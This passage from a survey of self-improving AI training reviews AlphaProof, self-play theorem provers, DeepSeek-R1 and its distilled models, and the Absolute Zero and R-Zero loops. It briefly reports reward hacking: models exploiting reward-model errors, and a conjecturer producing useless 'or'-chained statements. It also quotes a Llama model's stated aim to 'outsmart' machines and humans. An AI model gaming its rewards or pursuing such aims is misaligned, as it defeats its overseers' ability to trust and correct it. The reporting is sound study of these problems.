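The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first. On the olympiad problems, each tenfold increase added 4 to 5 points throughout, so the gains hadn't levelled off, but the later ones required enormous amounts of computation.

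AlphaProof was much weaker in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. With the largest compute budget, it solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, with a first-attempt accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 76.9% in number theory and 81.3% in algebra. This suggests that AlphaProof was weakest where it had the poorest supply of good training problems, though combinatorics problems may also be harder to prove.

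### The 2024 olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The team had stopped AlphaProof's main training before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though they couldn't translate one of them, a combinatorics problem, on the first day.

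Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof disproved as many wrong ones as it could. It eliminated 99% and 98% of the candidates for two of the problems it went on to solve, but only 7% for the third.

AlphaProof solved three problems, training for two to three days on variants of each. One was the hardest in the competition, which only five human contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. With the geometry problem, the combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. Human contestants have only hours, so the result shows what the method could solve but not how efficiently.

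### What came from people and what came from models

| | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | About 1 million in ordinary language, and about 3,500 written in Lean | About 80 million Lean statements, plus the variants |
| Proofs | Mathlib, the source of about 300,000 proof steps | The proofs and disproofs that made up 90% of the main training data |
| Verifier | Lean and its axioms | The weak AlphaProof that checked translations |

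People also wrote the definitions and theorems in Mathlib that AlphaProof's proofs rely on, and DeepMind added about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics. The loop also depended on a second model, Gemini, which wrote the translations and most of the variants. No human had to write or check AlphaProof's proofs, but every statement in the main run traced back to a problem that a person had thought up.

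### Provers that write their own conjectures

A fixed set of statements eventually stops being useful for training a prover. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a prover that practises on 100 known theorems plus Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem. Once it can prove the 100 theorems, it stops improving, because Goldbach's conjecture is so much harder that no small change to the prover makes a visible difference. The paper proposes treating conjecturing and proving as a single problem.

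Expert iteration ran into this limit in practice. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU-days to run it on Lean Workbook, a large set of problems translated into Lean by machine. Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that this run proved only 13.2% of the statements, and that 98.5% of the computation used to search for proofs produced none. They saw the same thing in an experiment with another proof assistant, Isabelle, where at one stage their model made 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements and 131 succeeded, about one in 19,000.

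Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) adds a proposer, called the conjecturer. It takes a statement that the prover has already proved, along with the proof, and generates a related statement. For example, from 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it generated the conjecture that (1 + x)^(2n) ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The prover splits its attempts equally between the conjectures and the unproved statements in the dataset.

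The conjecturer then trains on its best conjectures, which are difficult to choose. A conjecture qualifies only if the prover proves it at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. A filter removes conjectures that are long compared with their proofs, since these tend to be complicated without being interesting. In early tests, the conjecturer drifted towards algebra whatever the starting topic, so Dong and Ma gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved statements.

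In the Isabelle run, the prover succeeded on at least 47% of the conjectures, so it had far more to learn from. In Lean, STP ran for 48 rounds, produced 3.6 million conjectures, attempted 241 million proofs, and proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook. It also improved on the test half of miniF2F.

| | At least one proof in 128 attempts | In 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% |
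| After 24 rounds | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| After 48 rounds | 61.2% | 65.0% |

With the smaller number of attempts, the gain fell from 6.8 points in the first 24 rounds to 4.0 in the next 24, even though the 48-round run also used practice problems from miniF2F itself. Dong and Ma produced the final model by training the starting model again on the best of the accumulated proofs, so all of its improvement came from that data. Leaving out the proofs of conjectures lowered the score from 61.2% to 58.3%.

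The 28.5% understates how well STP did. Dong and Ma examined 20 statements that STP failed to prove and found that 13 were impossible to prove, often because the original problem left out an assumption. If that sample is representative, only about 54% of Lean Workbook is provable, and STP proved roughly half of the provable statements.

### Why conjecturers drift

In theory, a prover and a conjecturer can keep improving together. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) represents theorems as points in a network and the conjecturer as a random walk between related theorems. It proves that the prover learns more theorems from round to round under certain conditions, including that the network is sufficiently connected. In practice, the conjecturer can drift toward conjectures that don't help the prover improve.

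In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop for 200 rounds on 3,323 problems. A conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty learned to write long statements that join many claims with "or". Over 80% of its conjectures eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the real problems. These conjectures were hard for the prover, and Lean could check them, but practising on them did little to help with the real problems.

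Their solution was a third copy of the model, the guide, which scores each conjecture for relevance to an unsolved problem and for simplicity. The conjecturer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is the prover's failure rate, except that it is zero if the prover never succeeds or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30%. A conjecture proved in one of eight attempts gets 7/8. An ugly conjecture can still get a high R_solve, but a low guide score now cancels that out.

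Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the loop would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the guide and 65.5% without it. That difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fit. Both beat ordinary reinforcement learning without conjectures, whose estimated limit was 7% lower than with the guide. A conjecturer that never saw the unsolved problems gave no benefit. One that doesn't learn, like the variant writer in AlphaProof, helped at first, but the prover soon mastered all the problems it produced.

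With the guide, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion. But the comparison favors the small model, which had roughly a thousand or more attempts at each problem and was training on those problems, while the large model had four attempts at each. The researchers also refined the guide themselves, reading its conjectures during a long test run and rewriting its instructions whenever they noticed a new flaw.

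### General models overtake the specialists

By late 2026, general-purpose language models had overtaken these specialised provers. The h1 system of Moalla and colleagues gives such models simple tools for writing Lean, reading its error messages and trying again. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the system solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, for about $8 each. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's score of 50 for under $0.30 per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

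h1 never updates the model's weights, so it amplifies without distilling and is not a self-generated data loop. The companies don't reveal enough about how they trained the models to show how much came from self-generated proofs, so these results don't count for or against AlphaProof's method. They do show that a prover no longer needs its own large training run in Lean to be strong. AlphaProof still has some use as a component. AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system that combines it with language models, solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős on which all 16 of h1's attempts failed.

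### What a checker cannot supply

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. h1 disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved, because someone had left out a condition when writing it in Lean. Hubert and colleagues also found miniF2F problems with contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Such mistakes do limited harm in training, because a model can practice on any definite statement, but they matter a great deal when someone wants to use the result.

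Lean also doesn't measure whether a statement is worth proving. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks formal verifiers as the most reliable source of feedback, but treats choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem that better verifiers don't solve. Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer, for example, filled its training data with correct but useless theorems. Hubert and colleagues likewise describe mathematical taste as an open question, and note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics requires inventing new ones.

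A checked proof may also establish only an old or minor result. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of Erdős's problems, and another AI system wrote the proofs in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of the problems had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test, and that others were open but minor and could be solved with known methods.

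## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning whose output trains other models

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Like the models in the STaR and ReST-EM experiments, it learned from its own attempts at problems with known answers, but on a far larger scale. DeepSeek then used some of the resulting text to train other models. The company described the process in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September.

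### R1-Zero: learning from answers alone

The chain starts with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek then trained it further by reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero.

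For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. A program gives each attempt a reward r for reaching the correct answer and for following a simple format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Suppose that only correctness counts. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each of those gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A single correct attempt among 16 would get 3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. STaR discarded every wrong attempt, whereas GRPO uses wrong attempts whenever there is a correct one to compare them with.

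DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning questions for its reinforcement learning: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The verifier was an answer key or a set of program tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also avoided scoring the reasoning with a neural network, because models in large training runs learn to exploit the network's mistakes (reward hacking).

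R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work, which the training did not directly reward. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Part of the improvement in accuracy came suddenly, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps.

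R1's amplifier was repeated sampling, together with the longer reasoning the model learned to do. DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's, but couldn't get the model to keep improving with it. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and limiting the number of branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. AlphaGo's search also relied on a network that judged positions, and DeepSeek found it hard to train an equivalent for partial solutions.

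The results depended heavily on the base model. In early tests, DeepSeek's models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. R1-Zero's base model may also have learned from other AI systems, because some web pages in its training data contained answers by OpenAI's models. To check whether the method depended on such data, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, versus 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. So the method can work without a reasoning model's output in the base model's data, though the result was far below R1-Zero's.

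### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at tasks such as writing, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four steps, three of which produced intermediate models:

1. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and a filter kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. DeepSeek-V3, the finished assistant built on the same base model, rewrote more of it in that style, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning V3-Base on this data gave Dev1.
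2. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers turned Dev1 into Dev2. An extra reward encouraged the model to reason in one language.
3. Dev2 wrote solutions to a larger set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined 804,745 samples. This gave Dev3.
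4. A second round of reinforcement learning, on both reasoning problems and general requests, turned Dev3 into R1.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
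| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers preferred by an AI judge) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming and at giving answers that people would want to read, but R1-Zero's leads on CNMO and GPQA were statistically significant. R1 was therefore not clearly the better reasoner. In mathematics and science, the chain mostly made R1-Zero's ability more usable.

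### Where human data came back in

People had supplied the questions and answers from the start. People were also involved in step 1 to improve readability, which DeepSeek describes as mainly a product decision. This change left Dev1 scoring 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, though reinforcement learning later recovered most of the loss. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the first fine-tuning set. The reward for using one language also slightly reduced performance in a test on a smaller model.

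The other reason was the lack of a verifier for tasks such as writing. For these tasks, DeepSeek used examples that people had written or checked, along with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and the safety model on 106,000 labelled responses. When DeepSeek trained with the helpfulness model for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. ReST's translation models had a similar problem. DeepSeek therefore used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

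Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. This fits R1's results in mathematics and programming, but it is less true of its other abilities, for which DeepSeek still relied on human data.

*DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of the whole process at only $294,000 in rented computing time, excluding the training of the base model. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of this, and producing the fine-tuning data for just $10,000.

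### Smaller models trained on the same samples

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 samples from step 3, with no reinforcement learning. It calls these models distillations of R1, although the reasoning samples came from Dev2. To see whether a small model could do as well without these samples, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

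| Model (scores in %) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev2, the source of the reasoning samples | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on the samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The model trained on the samples scored higher on every test, by 26 points on AIME. It nearly matched Dev2 in mathematics with about a twentieth of the parameters, but was well behind in science. The samples totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of V3-Base's training text. Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

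The comparison shows that a large model can teach a small one solutions that the small one would struggle to find itself. It doesn't show that distillation needs less computation overall, because most of the computation had already gone into the teacher. Distilled models can also improve with further training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) applied prolonged reinforcement learning to the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and improved its results by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

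### Teaching a weaker model and teaching a better one

Forecasts of self-driven progress depend on a model producing training data for a better model, not only for smaller ones. None of the six distilled models beat R1 on any reasoning benchmark DeepSeek reported for them, so they are not examples of this.

The closest example in the chain is the step from Dev2 to Dev3. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on Dev2's filtered solutions and the additional data. The resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, compared with Dev2's 74.0%. The difference is only about one problem, since the test has 30, but Dev3 also did slightly better on the other four benchmarks in the table. A student can outdo its teacher because the filter removes the teacher's mistakes. But as in STaR, both models came from the same base model, so the result does not show what a stronger base model would learn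 from a weaker model's output.

DeepSeek-V3 helped produce R1 by rewriting R1-Zero's reasoning and grading some of the answers, although it scored only 39.2% on AIME, about half of R1's score. It could do this because R1-Zero had already found the solutions and V3 had a reference answer to compare each response with. A weaker model can usefully edit or grade a stronger model's work even when it could not have solved the problems itself.

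### What laboratories have disclosed

DeepSeek's report gives an unusually clear picture of how a laboratory's earlier models help to train its later ones.

| Model | What it contributed to R1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Programs that generate test cases for 7,655 programming contest problems |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rewritten reasoning, grades for answers, and comparisons for training the helpfulness reward model |
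| R1-Zero | Reasoning for the first fine-tuning set |
| Dev2 | About 600,000 correct solutions for the second set |

The test cases show one model helping to build the verifier for another. DeepSeek filtered the tests that V2.5 generated, first discarding those that gave wrong results on programs known to be correct, then selecting those that exposed faults in programs known to be wrong. These programs were earlier contest submissions, so the verifier's reliability came partly from them.

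DeepSeek's account covers R1 and the distilled models, but not training a new base model on R1's output, which would be closer to what the forecasts require. The company also says it deliberately used no synthetic data when pre-training V3-Base.

Models do help choose pre-training data elsewhere. According to Yang and colleagues, the makers of the open dataset FineWeb-Edu had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate documents for educational value, then trained a classifier on its ratings to filter web text. The filtering improved results on two knowledge benchmarks by 12% and 24%. The earlier model helped select the documents, but people had written them.

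Information on other companies is much vaguer. Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and cites guesses that generating data takes around 20% of their computation. Neither figure shows how much of a new model's improvement comes from an older model's output. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, illicitly trained their models on the outputs of larger ones. If so, stronger models were again mostly training weaker ones.

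The supply of training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, still depends heavily on people. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. For example, he needs expert attackers for tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, and there are few to hire.

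### Does the training create ability or reliability?

R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME could mean that it learned to solve problems V3-Base could not, or that training made it consistently solve problems V3-Base already solved occasionally. In the second case, the data R1-Zero passed on contained little that V3-Base could not have produced with enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring pass@k at large values of k. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or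 hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Tests in programming and visual reasoning gave similar results.

In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. To see how both can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

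A model given hundreds of attempts may reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. By contrast, a distilled model, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen on its 800,000 samples, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Training on a stronger model's output had given it ways of solving problems that its base model lacked.

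These are strong results for the training methods of the time, but the experiments didn't include R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more training would change the results. NVIDIA tested longer training with ProRL, published later in 2025, and says it expanded the range of problems models could solve. The gains eventually plateaued, so the company's next method, BroRL, samples more attempts per problem to try to overcome the plateau.

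### Evidence from 2026

Several newer experiments support the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But longer training did modestly improve reasoning. After a run had appeared to level off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when formatting errors were ignored.

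*Select and Improve* (2026) varied what models knew before reinforcement learning began. Some had learned to reason only forwards from the start of a problem, others only backwards from the goal, and others both ways. On longer problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50%. Models that knew both methods did better because they learned which one suited each problem, but they didn't invent a third. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and concluded that training changed the probabilities of their outputs but not how they represented errors in arithmetic.

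Greater reliability can still amount to a new ability on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, it will finish without an error only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them, but it shows why a model that has learned no new steps may produce solutions that its predecessor almost never could.

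In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer another interpretation of the fall in pass@k. They point out that if a model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably almost 100% already. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model loses rare solutions to other problems. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems) raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

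During that training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Chance may explain some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can easily fail it 256 times. In a more direct test, the model was trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, even though it had no correct attempts to copy and could only learn to avoid wrong ones.

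Losing rare solutions matters when a model generates its own training data, because the next round can only select from what the model produces. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends protecting problems that the base model solves only occasionally instead of training equally hard on all problems. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

The best evidence for new ability comes from an artificial task in which researchers controlled everything the base model had seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on rules for replacing strings of letters, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems could not be solved within that limit by applying one rule at a time.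 On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model solved none in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

It did so by combining rules. For example, it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a", a valid shortcut that had never appeared as a step in its training data. These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed them. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection sampling, as in STaR. With this method, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off. When a solution reached the right answer despite an invalid step, the model learned to copy that step too, whereas GRPO discouraged steps that were more common in failed attempts. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits.

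So reinforcement learning can build new procedures from skills a model already has, at least when the problems include easier ones to start from. This is a narrower ability than discovering any method at all, but much of mathematics and programming consists of combining known steps. In most of the experiments with ordinary language models, reinforcement learning still did more to improve reliability than to produce new procedures.

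Problems that the model never solves remain the hardest case, since they give no signal under GRPO. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher to get past this. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. A few dozen well-chosen solutions were enough to extend a model's range, but the most capable model in a field has no stronger model to write them.

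## Absolute Zero and R-Zero: models that write their own problems

DeepSeek-R1 found its own solutions, but people had supplied its questions and answers. Two training loops published in 2025 work without either. In both, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them, as in the theorem provers that write their own conjectures. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) checks the answers with a Python interpreter. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses no outside check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

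### Absolute Zero: problems checked by running code

Each problem in Absolute Zero starts from a Python program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. Hiding one of these gives three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input. Any input that produces the right output counts.
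- In induction, it sees half of a set of input–output pairs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests the result on the hidden pairs too, so the solver can't succeed by memorising the ones it saw.

One model both proposes and solves the problems. As proposer, it sees a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. For deduction and abduction tasks, it writes only a program and an input, and the interpreter supplies the output. The proposer therefore doesn't need to produce the answer to its own problem, and the solver can learn from outputs that the model could not have predicted. The interpreter also screens out programs that crash, import forbidden packages or give different results on two runs. The loop began with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

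Zhao and colleagues trained several base models this way and tested them on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks. Each model's overall score is the average of its programming and mathematics scores.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
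| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points higher than the best model of its size trained on human problems. That comparison favors Absolute Zero, because the two models had different starting points. The general Qwen2.5 model scored 46.8 after training with Absolute Zero and 48.6 after training on 57,000 human problems. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 46.7. Among models that started from the coding model, the Absolute Zero version did much better than those trained on human data, the best of which scored 44.3. Problems the model wrote itself were roughly as useful as human ones at this scale.

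Most of the benefit came from solving problems rather than from learning to write better ones. When the team left the proposer untrained, the general 7-billion-parameter model still scored 45.4. It scored 43.3 when the team used only deduction tasks and 43.8 when they hid earlier tasks from the proposer, so variety mattered more than the proposer's training.

On tests that resembled the training tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger coding models kept improving. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a loop still needs oversight. The Llama model occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, such as a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

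### Why a half-solved problem teaches the most

A proposer needs a reward for writing problems of the right difficulty. Suppose a solver makes ten attempts at a problem. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and training pushes the solver towards or away from each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the average.

If five attempts succeed, the average is 0.5. Each correct attempt gets a push of +0.5 and each wrong one a push of −0.5, so the sizes of the ten pushes add up to 5. If only one succeeds, it gets +0.9 and the other nine get −0.1 each, for a total of 1.8. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every attempt equals the average and the total is zero. In general, n attempts with a success rate of p give a total of

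2n·p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. R-Zero trains with GRPO, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the difference to 10 against 6, but the half-solved problem still comes out ahead.

Huang and colleagues justify their reward with a related result. The gap between the current solver and the best one that training could reach is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a setting of the training method. This lower bound is largest for problems the solver gets right half the time, so those problems guarantee the most room for improvement, but harder problems could still offer as much or more.

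The two loops implement the idea with different rewards. R-Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when p is ½. Absolute Zero gives a reward of 1 − p, or zero if p is 0 or 1, so the reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely, but sometimes, gets right.

| Successes in ten attempts | p(1 − p) | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
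| 3 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared such rewards within its own loop, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The average score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, and 44.9 with SPICE's own, which, like R-Zero's, peaks at a success rate of one half. This supports aiming for a success rate near one half when the loop has a trustworthy answer to each problem. R-Zero lacks such answers, and the same target causes trouble there.

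### R-Zero: a majority vote in place of a verifier

R-Zero trains the proposer and the solver as two separate copies of a base model. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for 5 steps against a frozen solver. Its reward is highest when half of the solver's ten answers agree with the most common one, and it pays a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. A filter keeps the questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
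3. The solver trains for 15 steps to give the labelled answers.

The p in R-Zero's reward therefore measures how often answers agree, not how often they are correct. A question on which half the answers agree is a good one to learn from if the majority answer is right, but at that level of agreement the majority answer is likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues measured the average mathematics score after each round for three sizes of Qwen3. They also compared samples of the 4-billion-parameter model's labels with answers from two stronger models, Gemini and GPT-4o, to estimate how many of the labels were correct.

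| Round | Score, 0.6 billion | Score, 1.7 billion | Score, 4 billion | Correct labels, by Gemini | Correct labels, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.77 | 32.71 | 42.58 | – | – |
| 1 | 27.39 | 39.19 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 27.15 | 39.20 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 25.05 | 37.03 | 49.07 | 48.8% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 25.15 | 38.27 | 46.52 | 42.2% | – |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points, 5.5 of them in the first round, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.64 to 53.62 over three rounds, also with most of the gain in the first.

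Some of the fall in label accuracy comes from harder questions. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. The proposer made the questions harder, as intended, but they became too hard for the solver to label as reliably. The two judges' estimates of label accuracy differ by up to 14 points, which also shows how hard it is to check such data without a proper verifier.

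Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse after a round in which about 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model improved in a round where fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lose variety and amplify their own biases. Results were worse when one model played both roles. Its score peaked in the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct.

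Within those limits, the loop did well. Three rounds of R-Zero brought the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 49.07, slightly above the 48.99 it reached with reinforcement learning on a human-labelled mathematics dataset. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by training on the human data gave a higher score than either, 51.34.

Having a real verifier also did not give Absolute Zero a clear early lead. When Liu and colleagues ran both systems on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Absolute Zero averaged 40.7 and R-Zero 39.5 across eleven benchmarks. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues ran both on seven mathematics benchmarks and found R-Zero ahead, 48.94 to 46.51. R-Zero trained directly on mathematics, while Absolute Zero trained only on code.

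### The human data behind "zero data"

Both papers have "zero data" in their titles, meaning that people supplied no problems or solutions for the loop. But the base models had already learned from human text, which is why they can write a plausible competition problem on request. Llama's small gains suggest that the quality of the base model matters a great deal.

Researchers also steered the proposer by choosing the subject, style and expected difficulty of its questions. In R-Zero, the proposer is instructed to act as an expert setter of competition problems and to aim for a question that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

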